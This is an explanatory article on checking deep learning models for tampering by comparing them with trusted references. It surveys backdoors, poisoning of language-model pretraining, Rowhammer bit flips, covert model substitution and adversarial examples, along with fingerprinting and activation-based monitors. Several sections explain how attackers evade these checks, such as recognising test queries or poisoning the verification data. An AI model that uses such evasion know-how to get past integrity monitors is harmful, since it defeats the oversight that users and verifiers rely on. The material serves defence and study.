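# Detecting tampering with deep learning models by measuring similarity

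## Checking a model against a trusted reference

A deep learning model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who can write to the file that holds the weights can change what the model does, and the change may be hard to notice. For example, a tampered face recognition system can still identify everyone correctly except a person wearing a particular pair of glasses. Similarity-based integrity checks look for such changes by comparing something observable now, such as the model's answers to a few chosen pictures, with a record from when the model was trustworthy. They raise an alarm when the two differ too much.

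Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, but much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns language models that companies serve over the internet. Both settings involve a provider and a verifier. The provider trains or hosts the model under examination, called the suspect model, and may be dishonest or may have let an intruder in. The verifier, who may be the model's owner, a paying customer or a public authority, compares the suspect model with a trusted reference, which is either a copy of the same model or a set of models. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes the simplest arrangement, in which a customer uploads a model to a cloud company, keeps a copy, and wants to know whether the company is still running the model it received.

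### What a classifier computes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants (biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's internal activations, and they feed the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

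pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A toy classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, has two neurons in its last hidden layer. For one photograph, their activations are (1, 2). The final weights are (0, 1) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (0.3, −0.1) for fox, and the biases are zero. Multiplying the activations by each class's weights and adding the products gives the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The top-1 label, the class with the highest score, is cat.

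Now an intruder raises one of the dog weights from 1 to 1.4. The dog logit rises to 1.4, and the probabilities become 0.59, 0.32 and 0.09. The top-1 label is still cat, so a verifier who reads only labels cannot detect the change from this photograph, but one who reads probabilities can see that the probability of cat has fallen by seven percentage points. The two hidden activations are unchanged because the altered weight comes after them. Whether a check can detect a change therefore depends on where the change is and what the verifier can read.

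Language models also end with a softmax, but their classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and there are tens of thousands of them. The model usually picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Services that reveal scores tend to give log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the softmax values.

### Integrity, secrecy and ownership

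One definition of *integrity* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms is that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since it was created, transmitted or stored. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems, which have integrity if they are free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise their outputs or behaviour. The paper lists integrity alongside confidentiality and availability, the two other classic aims of information security. Stealing a copy of a model's weights breaches confidentiality but not integrity, while planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, breaches integrity even if no secret leaks.

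Here, an integrity violation means a change to the model itself, relative to the copy its owner approved. Some authors, including Vassilev in a presentation of NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning, use the term for anything that causes incorrect model output, which would include a doctored picture shown to an intact model. If the approved copy already contained a backdoor, matching it doesn't show that a model is safe.

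Ownership checks also compare two models, but they look for similarity that survives modification, whereas integrity checks look for similarity that modification breaks. An owner who suspects that a rival is selling a stolen copy of a model expects the thief to have disguised it. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways of doing this: training the copy a little further, deleting its less important weights, or training a new model to imitate it. An ownership test has to work despite all of these, a property called robustness, and it must not flag models that someone else trained independently.

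Ownership claims and integrity checks call for different test inputs, the inputs that a verifier sends to a suspect model to compare its answers with the reference model's. A small set of these inputs, stored with the reference model's answers, is a fingerprint. Yang and colleagues start from an input that the model classifies with confidence, find the smallest alteration that changes the label, and then exaggerate that alteration so that the input lands well past the boundary between the two classes. An input right on the boundary would change label as soon as a modification shifted the boundary slightly, which is unhelpful for an ownership claim but useful for detecting tampering. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) describes a similar contrast in watermarks, patterns that an owner embeds in a model. Early watermarks served rights management, while "fragile" ones, which retraining corrupts,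 serve integrity. If a suspect model matches a fingerprint on 97 of 100 inputs, an ownership examiner may regard the case as proved, even though the same result would reveal a problem to an integrity examiner who expected 100 matches.

### When a hash is enough

Cryptographic hashing is the standard way to check whether a file matches a trusted reference. A cryptographic hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string called a digest, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), any change to the input will with very high probability change the digest, and finding two inputs with the same digest is computationally infeasible. A verifier who has the suspect model's file can compute its digest and compare it with the approved file's recorded digest. If they match, the suspect file is the approved file. Measuring similarity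 cannot improve on this check, so the methods in the following sections are worth using only where a hash is not enough.

Comparing file hashes is often not enough, and the most common reason is that the verifier doesn't have the model file. With black-box access, a verifier can send inputs and read answers but cannot see the weights. It could ask the provider for a hash, but He and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can return a false one. The provider could store the original model on one disk, hash that, and serve a cheaper or altered model from another. Signed files and attested hardware can partly solve this problem, but they require the provider's cooperation.

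When a provider trains a model to order, there is no approved file to hash. The verifier could repeat the training with the same data and compare the results, but two honest runs rarely produce the same weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit numbers: adding 65504 and −65504 and then 1 gives 1, whereas adding −65504 and 1 first, and then 65504, gives 0. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add in different orders and round at different points. On one short multiplication, an Nvidia L40S returned 0 and an A100 returned 0.0020.

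Training magnifies such small differences. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice. The only difference between the runs was one starting weight, which they changed by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the two models' accuracies were more than ten percentage points apart, though by the end of training both classified about 90% of test images correctly. They also trained a hundred copies for each ordinary source of randomness. The copies' accuracy varied by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but pairs of copies gave different labels on 10.5 to 10.7% of the test images. A verifier who required 95% agreement with a retrained reference would therefore reject the typical honest model.

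Exact repetition is possible with effort. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results and recorded the rounding decisions for the verifier to reuse. They got identical models on three types of GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Both models are tiny by current standards. Badash and colleagues also object to the storage the rounding records require. Their own system reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, as long as the verifier knows which GPU did the work.

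The same rounding affects a finished model in use. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying language-model services, explains that the order of additions can depend on how many requests the server is handling at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits at different times. If the software is deterministic and the model and device are fixed, a verifier can again require the logits to match exactly, but if several kinds of machine are acceptable, it has to tolerate some harmless variation.

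An integrity check must also handle changes that the owner permits. Hoque, Riya and Sun (2023), in *Deep Learning model integrity checking mechanism using watermarking technique*, argue that hashing does not suit a model that keeps learning from new data, because every update requires a new digest, which they consider too computationally demanding. Computing a digest takes little work compared with training, so this seems the weaker part of their argument. The bigger problem is that authorised and malicious updates both produce a mismatch, so somebody has to vouch for every new version. Measuring similarity instead of comparing hashes does not solve this by itself. Users of *VerIDeep*, for example, must also make a new fingerprint after each update. A check that allows some changes needs a rule about which ones, and an attacker will try to stay within that rule.

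### The parts of a similarity check

Every check of this kind uses a measure s to compare a trusted record R with an observation O, then decides whether to raise an alarm by comparing the result with a threshold t. If s measures similarity, the check raises an alarm when s(R, O) < t. If s measures distance, it does so when s(R, O) > t.

Michscan, by Paul and Zuzak, uses power consumption to check small models that run on a microcontroller, without reading the weights or needing help from the models' owner. The record is a template of the device's power consumption, which the user makes in a safe place before deployment. The observation is the power consumption measured later, while the model processes an input. The measure is the correlation between the two. A statistical test converts it into the probability that an unmodified model would produce such readings, and the user sets a threshold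 on that probability. Noise was the main obstacle. With a single reading, the correlations for the intact and poisoned models hardly differed, but averaging 150 readings produced a clear gap. The finished method needed only five runs of the model, and across 1,600 test cases it detected every modification without a false alarm. This is a strong result for four small models on one type of chip, but customers of a cloud service can't use the method because they can't attach a probe to the provider's hardware.

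For comparing lists of numbers the most familiar measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The toy classifier's logits were (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) before tampering and (2.0, 1.4, 0.1) after. Their dot product is 4 + 1.4 + 0.01 = 5.41, and their lengths are √5.01 ≈ 2.238 and √5.97 ≈ 2.443. The cosine similarity is therefore about 5.41 / 5.469 ≈ 0.989, where 5.469 is the product of the lengths.

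Whether a cosine similarity of 0.989 is low enough to suggest tampering depends on how much untampered copies vary. Cosine similarity can also mislead. Doubling all three original logits leaves it at exactly 1, although the probability of cat rises from 0.66 to 0.86. Adding 1 to each original logit instead changes no probabilities, yet it lowers the cosine to 0.961, further than the real tampering did. A verifier therefore has to pick a measure that responds only to the changes that matter.

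### Thresholds and errors

Moving the threshold makes either false alarms or missed tampering less common, but makes the other more common. The false-positive rate is the share of untampered cases that a check wrongly flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of tampered cases that it correctly flags. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats checking a language-model service as a statistical test. The null hypothesis, or starting assumption, is that the provider's answers follow the same probability distribution as the advertised model's, and the verifier rejects it only on strong evidence. The significance level is the false-positive rate that the verifier accepts in advance, often 0.05. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. A test whose power is no higher than its significance level is useless, because it flags dishonest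 providers no more often than honest ones.

Youden's J is the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate (the share of untampered cases that pass) minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for guessing. Suppose a check flags 180 of 200 tampered models and 50 of 1,000 untampered ones. The true-positive rate is 0.90 and the true-negative rate is 0.95, so J is 0.85.

Even with a good J, most alarms can be false if tampering is rare. If the same check runs on 10,000 models and only 10 have been tampered with, it will catch about 9 of them and raise about 500 false alarms. The true-positive rate also applies only to the kinds of tampering included in the trial.

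### What the verifier can compare

A verifier's access to a model limits how it can check the model against a reference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations of AI models. White-box access means that the verifier can read the weights and internal activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places a "grey-box" level between the two, with a limited view of the internals. It counts log probabilities as grey-box, while Cai and colleagues treat them as an extra that some black-box services provide. The label matters less than the information the service returns. Of eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four returned no log probabilities, two returned them for a single token, and five returned them for the top 5 or top 20 tokens. Providers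 can also withdraw information. Several restricted a feature of their services after researchers used it to reconstruct full sets of logits.

| What the verifier compares | Trusted record | Access to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming inputs | A verification set, that is, stored trusted samples | None to the weights, but a position from which to read inputs as they arrive |
| Outputs (labels, probabilities or logits) | The reference model's outputs for the same inputs | Black-box, if the service returns the scores that the measure needs |
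| Internal activations | The reference model's activations for the same inputs | White-box, or a grey-box view of the relevant layer |
| Weights | The reference model's weights | White-box |
| Samples of text | Texts that the reference model wrote for the same prompts | Black-box, with repeated queries |

These requirements apply only to the suspect model. Preparing a check may require much more access to the reference model. In what Paul and Zuzak call "limited black-box" methods, a customer can run the test inputs without seeing inside the suspect model, but only someone with the reference model's weights can design those inputs. Sampled text needs a different method because a language model that picks its tokens at random can answer the same prompt in two ways even if nobody has tampered with it. A single differing reply is therefore not evidence of tampering, and the verifier has to compare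 many replies from each model.

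## What attackers change and what they know

Comparing a suspect model with a trusted record can reveal an attack only if the attack changes what is being compared. For example, an attacker can make a traffic-sign classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs by corrupting its training, flipping a bit in the computer's memory, or altering the sign without changing the model.

### Backdoors with a trigger

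*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first showed that a deep network could carry a backdoor. It considers a user who sends a network design and training data to an outside trainer, and who accepts the returned model if its accuracy on a private set of labelled pictures reaches a chosen level. A dishonest trainer adds pictures of signs that carry a small sticker, the trigger, and gives them the label it wants. The finished model has the structure the user ordered and differs from an honest one only in its weights.

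Gu and colleagues used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of their triggers. On ordinary pictures, the backdoored classifier was 89.3% accurate, compared with 90.0% for one without the backdoor. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the backdoored classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the classifier identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

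The user's accuracy test misses the backdoor because none of the test pictures has a yellow square on it, and adding more ordinary pictures doesn't help. The drop of 0.7 percentage points isn't suspicious either, because with 1,000 test pictures, an accuracy of about 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or about 0.95 points, from the choice of pictures alone. According to Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, an effective backdoor must keep accuracy on clean data nearly equal to that of a clean model and have a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. A competent attacker has therefore made sure that the model passes an accuracy test.

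Average accuracy can still hide an attack's side effects. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy on clean signs fell only to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who measured accuracy for each class separately, and knew what an untampered model achieves, would have had reason to suspect tampering.

Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that pick out visual features) that became active only when the trigger was present. Even a verifier who can read activations may therefore need an input that resembles the trigger. The backdoor also remained after a user retrained the final layers to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean pictures, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network built from an original without the backdoor, but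 its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present.

An attacker doesn't need to have trained the model or to have its training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, took published models and retrained only the later layers, using artificial inputs reconstructed from the models themselves. This took minutes to hours, and across five networks it added an average of 2.35% to the error on the original test data. They describe an attacker who downloads a self-driving network, alters it so that the car makes a U-turn at a special roadside sign, and republishes it. An honest original exists in this case, and a verifier with both files would find that the early layers match exactly and the later ones don't. The customer in *BadNets* has no honest original to compare with.

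### Semantic backdoors

Some backdoors need no sticker. In a semantic backdoor, certain natural inputs that are unlike the training data activate a class of the attacker's choosing. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, describe the attack as replacing the clean training set D with

D_p = D ∪ B

where B is a set of backdoor samples that all carry the same label t. The attacker chooses samples for B that overlap little with the original task, because otherwise the model would get worse at that task and might attract attention. Examples from earlier research include green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a vertically striped wall. For the sign classifier, the attacker might choose stop signs photographed in front of a particular landmark.

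Many backdoor detectors search for a small pattern that forces one class when added to any picture, and they report a backdoor if a very small pattern is enough. This search may miss a backdoor triggered by a landmark in the background, because the landmark may have no fixed pattern of pixels. Even an untampered classifier has to label every picture, including pictures unlike anything in its training data. Berta and colleagues call inputs that activate a class by accident "unintended" semantic backdoors. An unexpected label on an unusual picture is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the verifier knows how untampered models label the same picture.

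Berta and colleagues assume that the model's creator plants the backdoor, because an outsider would struggle to slip pictures unrelated to the task into the training data. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer, orders a model from a provider, and examines it. The authority knows the data and the training method, but a dishonest provider can try to hide its changes within the normal variation between honest training runs.

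### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning, or corrupting a model's training data, is the usual way to plant a backdoor, but it can also make a model fail on a whole class without any trigger. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee; extended version *VerIDeep*) reproduced two such attacks on a traffic-sign classifier that started at 95.6% accuracy. The attack meant to give stop signs any wrong label succeeded 98.6% of the time, and the one meant to turn "Stop" into "Speed 100km" succeeded 87.3% of the time.

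Such an attack barely lowers overall accuracy if stop signs are rare. If they make up 2% of the test pictures, misreading 87.3% of them lowers accuracy by at most 0.02 × 0.873, or about 1.7 percentage points, which leaves the classifier at around 93.9%. A customer who accepts anything above 93% would accept this model. Measuring accuracy on stop signs separately would expose the attack, because at most 13% of them would still get the right label. The same check would not expose Gu and colleagues' yellow-square backdoor, because that model classified 87.8% of clean stop signs correctly, compared with 89.7% for the model without the backdoor.

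Poisoning is a concern with language models for a different reason. Much of the text used in pretraining, their first and largest stage of training, comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would be an unrealistic amount for large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found instead that nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), even though the largest models trained on 20 times as much clean data. The poisoned share needed for the largest models was therefore about a twentieth of the share needed for the smallest.

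*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining poisoning from attacks on later training stages, which an attacker who can only publish on the web can't reach. Earlier studies found that behaviour planted in chatbots during pretraining could survive later fine-tuning. This paper examines whether it can also survive the training of an agent, a model that acts through software, and lead to an action in the agent's environment. Poison planted this early is likely to be in the approved reference model too, in which case comparing the two models can't reveal it.

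### Flipped bits

A computer stores each weight as a series of bits, and some bits affect its value far more than others. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives 32,768. An attacker can sometimes flip bits without permission to write to the model's memory, just by running a program on the same hardware. The program uses an effect called Rowhammer, in which reading one row of memory cells very rapidly makes neighbouring cells lose charge until some of their bits change.

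*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show this effect on a graphics processor's memory. Flipping a single bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which any accuracy test would catch. A carefully chosen flip can be much harder to notice. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), one flip planted a backdoor that worked on 99.6% of triggered inputs on average, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.06%. The data sets included traffic signs. A loss of 0.06 percentage points would mean 6 more mistakes in 10,000 pictures.

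Flipping a chosen bit is difficult on real hardware. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, note that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable and that their positions differ from chip to chip. Hammering also flips bits that the attacker didn't choose, which can weaken the backdoor and make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Roy, Wang and colleagues planned their attack around the flips that each chip would actually produce. In tests with two small image classifiers, they achieved success rates close to 90% on three memory chips, with accuracy on ordinary inputs above 83%.

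Error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, no longer seems an adequate defence for graphics processors. With error correction off, the attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of Nvidia workstation processor, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 attack. At that rate, several bits sometimes flip close together, which is more than error correction can repair. With error correction on, the attack still crashed one of these processors about once an hour and gained administrator privileges on it.

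*GPUBreach* (2026) shows why such privileges matter for model integrity. Its attack used bit flips to corrupt the tables that control access to memory. The attacker could then write to the memory of the graphics processor and the main computer, alter machine-learning models and steal cryptographic keys. With this access, an attacker no longer depends on which bits happen to flip. However, the paper demonstrated the full takeover on only one graphics processor, and the 2025 tests found no flips on an A100, a data-centre processor with a different type of memory.

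These attacks change the copy of the model in working memory but not the file on disk, so the file's hash still matches. Reloading the model replaces the altered weights, and Roy and colleagues say the attacks leave no forensic traces. To catch one, a verifier has to check the running model while the change is in place, either by checking its answers or by reading its weights from memory.

### Compression and substitution

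A provider can also breach a model's integrity just to save money. If a cloud company compresses a model without telling the customer, He and colleagues count that as an integrity attack. They reduced the numerical precision of an image classifier's weights, which shrank it to a quarter of its size and only lowered its accuracy from 87.59% to 86.94%. Such a provider isn't trying to make the model misread stop signs, but average accuracy doesn't show which pictures the compressed model now gets wrong.

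According to Cai and colleagues, a language model provider might replace the advertised model with a smaller member of the same family, a quantised version (which stores its weights with fewer bits), a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family. For example, a provider could charge for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and run the version with 70 billion. It might also redirect requests only when the advertised model is busy. The provider may mean no harm, but customers don't get what they paid for, and Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation or fine-tuning could inadvertently affect safety.

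Unlike a bit flip, compression changes almost every weight a little, so probabilities shift slightly on many inputs while most labels stay the same. If the provider substitutes a different model, the two models may have no corresponding weights, in which case the verifier has to compare their answers.

A provider can weaken the trace further by mixing models. If it sends each request to the advertised model with probability p and otherwise to the substitute, the answers follow the distribution

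P_mixed = p · P_spec + (1 − p) · P_alt

where P_spec and P_alt are the answer distributions of the advertised model and the substitute. The difference that a verifier can measure is then P_mixed − P_spec = (1 − p)(P_alt − P_spec). With p = 0.8, it is only a fifth of the difference between the two models.

Mixing does less to protect a provider that serves an image classifier with fixed answers, because a single wrong label is enough to reveal the substitute, unlike a single unexpected reply from a language model. Suppose each query has an 80% chance of going to the genuine classifier, and a verifier sends ten pictures that the substitute would label differently. The chance that all ten go to the genuine classifier is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the verifier has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one wrong label.

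### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make an intact model give a wrong answer. He and colleagues contrast it with the inputs they use to detect tampering. If f is the model, θ its weights and x an input, an adversarial change Δx produces

f(θ, x + Δx) ≠ f(θ, x)

whereas a test input z reveals a change Δθ in the weights when

f(θ + Δθ, z) ≠ f(θ, z)

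Adversarial and backdoor attacks can look the same on the road. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work in which stickers on a stop sign made an untampered classifier misread it, and their own backdoor also uses a sticker. But an adversarial attacker has to find a pattern that happens to fool the model, while a backdoor's author can choose almost any pattern and train the model to respond to it.

If a model reads a photograph of a stop sign as "speed limit", the cause could be an adversarial example or tampering with the model. A verifier with an exact copy of the approved model can distinguish the two by giving the copy the same photograph. If the copy reads "stop", somebody has changed the suspect model. If it also reads "speed limit", the fault is in the photograph or in the approved model itself. Comparing two intact models will never expose an adversarial example, so a defender has to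 examine incoming inputs to find one.

### When the change happens

The timing of an attack determines what trusted record the verifier can have. Guo and colleagues say that the attacker has full control when a customer outsources training, since the trainer can alter the data, the labels and the training procedure, and the customer can only examine the result. An attacker who only contributes some of the data has partial control and may have to leave the labelling to the honest trainer. Attacks that work under this restriction are called clean-label attacks, and a person checking the data for mislabelled examples won't find them.

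If an attacker swaps the model file in storage or during a download, an approved original exists, and a user who has its genuine hash can detect the change. Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained pretrained models from the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection, and found that an attacker could often have substituted a backdoored model.

At deployment, the approved file still exists for comparison, but the change can be temporary. A provider may use a cheaper model only at busy times, and a flipped bit lasts only until the model is reloaded, so a check that finds no tampering doesn't rule it out later in the day.

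Attackers can slowly poison a model that keeps learning. Gu and colleagues cite early work on Autograph, a system that learned to recognise malicious network traffic and updated itself as it ran. Attackers could make it learn signatures that matched harmless traffic. Similarly, an attacker could feed mislabelled pictures of stop signs to a classifier that retrains on pictures from passing cars. An owner who records a new reference after every update may gradually build the poison into the reference. Keeping the original reference avoids this, but every legitimate improvement then shows up as a difference too.

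### What the attacker knows about the check

The attacker in Roy and colleagues' work has the model's weights, which is realistic when they come from a public repository, but may know nothing about how the owner tests the model for tampering. Such an attacker tries to make the backdoor work and keep accuracy high, but has no reason to preserve other properties a verifier might measure.

Some detection methods assume a semi-honest provider, which *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) defines as one that may plant a backdoor but doesn't actively interfere with the check. In that paper, the provider can know everything about the model's structure and training, but not which detection method the customer will use. The customer orders the same model from two independent providers and looks for inconsistencies between the two copies, without needing a clean reference.

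Wang and colleagues say that the provider's ignorance keeps their method robust against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed around a particular defence. They assume this rather than test it, and the assumption is generous because a provider can read a published method. The assumption of non-interference is also doubtful for a hosted model, because a company willing to plant a backdoor may well be willing to give special treatment to requests that look like tests.

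A stricter assumption is that the attacker knows the checking algorithm but not the secret test inputs. He and colleagues tested one such attack, in which the attacker generated test inputs with the same algorithm and retrained the poisoned sign classifier on them to make it less sensitive to the customer's inputs. This made the tampering easier to detect, because the extra training moved the model even further from the original. The result covers only one evasion strategy and two poisoning attacks. Berta and colleagues also tested a provider that adapts its attack to avoid detection.

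Test inputs are hard to keep secret because the verifier has to send them to the provider, so He and colleagues require them to look like ordinary pictures. A provider that learns which pictures are tests can store the correct answers and return those instead of running the model. For a fingerprint of ten pictures, it needs to store only ten answers. Cai and colleagues describe the equivalent for language models, where the provider recognises well-known benchmark questions, sends them to the genuine model, and uses a cheaper one for everything else. Using new test inputs each time makes this harder, but researchers have also designed backdoors that queries cannot find.

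An intruder who can change the weights but not intercept the answers can't use a stored table of them. But one who knows the test inputs could try several changes on a private copy of the model and pick one that doesn't alter any of the expected answers. The table below lists the traces each attack leaves without this kind of evasion.

| Attack | What changes | Visible trace | Comparison that could reveal it |
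|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a trigger | Weights, through training or retraining | Wrong label when the trigger is present; some neurons respond only to it; small shifts elsewhere | Weights or activations; outputs on sensitive test inputs; incoming inputs that carry the trigger |
| Semantic backdoor | Weights, through extra training samples | Unusual answers to certain natural inputs outside the task | Outputs or activations on unusual inputs, against several honest models |
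| Targeted poisoning | Weights, through corrupted training data or updates | Many errors in one class, with little effect on overall accuracy | Outputs, class by class, against a reference from before the poisoning |
| Bit flips | One or a few weights in working memory | Running weights differ from the intact file; anything from a collapse in accuracy to a hidden backdoor | Weights read from memory; outputs of the running model |
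| Compression | Almost all weights, slightly | Small shifts in probabilities and a few changed labels | Weights; outputs on sensitive test inputs; many samples of text |
| Substitution | The whole model, for some or all requests | A different distribution of answers, fainter if the provider mixes models | Outputs, including log probabilities; many samples of text |
| Adversarial example | The input only | None in the model; the input may differ from normal ones | Incoming inputs against a verification set |

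## Comparing incoming inputs with a trusted verification set

Adversarial examples and images with a backdoor trigger both reach a classifier as inputs, so checking inputs as they arrive may stop either. Hou, Ai and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, IPDLS, in *Similarity-based integrity protection for deep learning systems*. It checks for anomalies by measuring how similar a suspicious sample is to the trusted samples in a verification set.

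Hou and colleagues objected that existing defences either caught only one kind of attack or needed too much computing power. They tested IPDLS on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. According to the paper's abstract, the method detected adversarial examples and backdoor attacks simultaneously. This supports the idea that one comparison can work against both attacks, but the abstract gives no detection or false-positive rates from which to judge its reliability. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already treated the two attacks together in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*.

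The methods below compare features or activations that a neural network calculates from a picture, rather than the raw pixels. Pixels are a poor choice because attackers try to change them as little as possible. In a common test of adversarial examples, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range, which leaves the picture almost identical to the original. An attack is more likely to show up in the features or activations, because the network has to start treating the picture differently somewhere between the pixels and the wrong answer.

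### Comparing activations with recorded ones

*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that runs beside a classifier and tries to flag its errors, whatever their cause. The defender builds a separate monitor for each class. For stop signs, for example, the defender runs every training picture labelled "stop" through the trained model and records the activations of the penultimate layer, just before the layer that produces the logits. The defender then separates the pictures the model classified correctly from those it misclassified.

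The first group is usually very large, so SENA keeps only the most typical tenth of it. It does this by placing a small bell curve on each recorded list of activations and adding the curves together, so that the total is high where many lists lie close together. The 10% with the highest totals become the representatives. SENA then measures the Euclidean distance

d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

between every pair of representatives, and between each representative and each misclassified picture.

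The two sets of distances usually overlap. SENA takes all the distances that are larger than the smallest one to a misclassified picture and smaller than the largest one between representatives. The threshold α is their mean μ plus their standard deviation σ:

α = μ + σ

When the model labels a new picture "stop", SENA calculates the average distance from that picture's activations to the stop-sign representatives. It raises an alarm if the average is greater than α.

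Suppose the penultimate layer has only one neuron. Four representatives have activations of 0, 2, 3 and 7, and one misclassified stop sign has an activation of 10. The distances between representatives are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and the distances to the misclassified picture are 3, 7, 8 and 10. Only 4 and 5 lie strictly between 3 and 7, so α is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. A new picture with an activation of 4 has an average distance of (4 + 2 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2.5 and passes. One with an activation of 9 has an average distance of (9 + 7 + 6 + 2) / 4 = 6 and sets off the alarm.

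Ferreira and colleagues scored SENA with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for random guessing. Across three types of adversarial attack, SENA scored between 0.47 and 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.38 and 0.50 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A simpler monitor that flags any answer with a low softmax probability never scored above 0.44. The gap was widest for projected gradient descent (PGD) on CIFAR-10, where SENA scored 0.68 and the simpler monitor 0.06. SENA's scores are still far from perfect, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that none of the monitors they compared was designed for adversarial attacks.

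They did not test backdoors, which could cause trouble for SENA because it takes its trusted representatives from the training data, which an attacker may have poisoned. For example, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class. If an attacker adds 500 triggered pictures to one class and the model learns the backdoor, SENA will count those pictures as correctly classified, because the model gives them the label they carry. SENA would then keep 550 of the 5,500 pictures as representatives. If the triggered pictures produce very similar activations, as they may, they could make up most of the 550, and a triggered input would look typical of its class. A defender who suspects poisoning therefore needs a verification set from a separate, trusted source.

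Soares, Angelov and Suri (2023), in *Similarity-based Deep Neural Network to Detect Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks*, built the comparison into the classifier itself. Their system, Sim-DNN, uses an existing network to turn pictures into lists of features and chooses typical training pictures from each class as prototypes. The similarity between a new picture x and a prototype π is

S(x, π) = 1 / (1 + ‖x − π‖² / ‖σ‖²)

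where ‖x − π‖ is the distance between their features and ‖σ‖ describes how widely the data spread. The similarity is 1 if the features are identical, 1/2 if the distance equals the spread, and 1/5 if it is twice the spread. Sim-DNN divides the similarity to the nearest prototype by the sum of the similarities to all prototypes. It keeps a running average of the results and flags a picture whose result falls more than a set number of standard deviations below that average.

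Soares and colleagues tested only adversarial examples, using pictures from ImageNet. Sim-DNN's detection rate, which they define as the share of all decisions that were correct, ranged from 66.1% to 81.1%. It generally rose with the strength of the attack. For one attack, it rose from 71.2% to 74.1% when the permitted change to each pixel quadrupled. This is a weakness because a careful attacker will use the faintest change that works. The running average may be another weakness, because an attacker who can send many slightly unusual pictures might gradually lower it until a more unusual one passes.

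### Following an input through the layers

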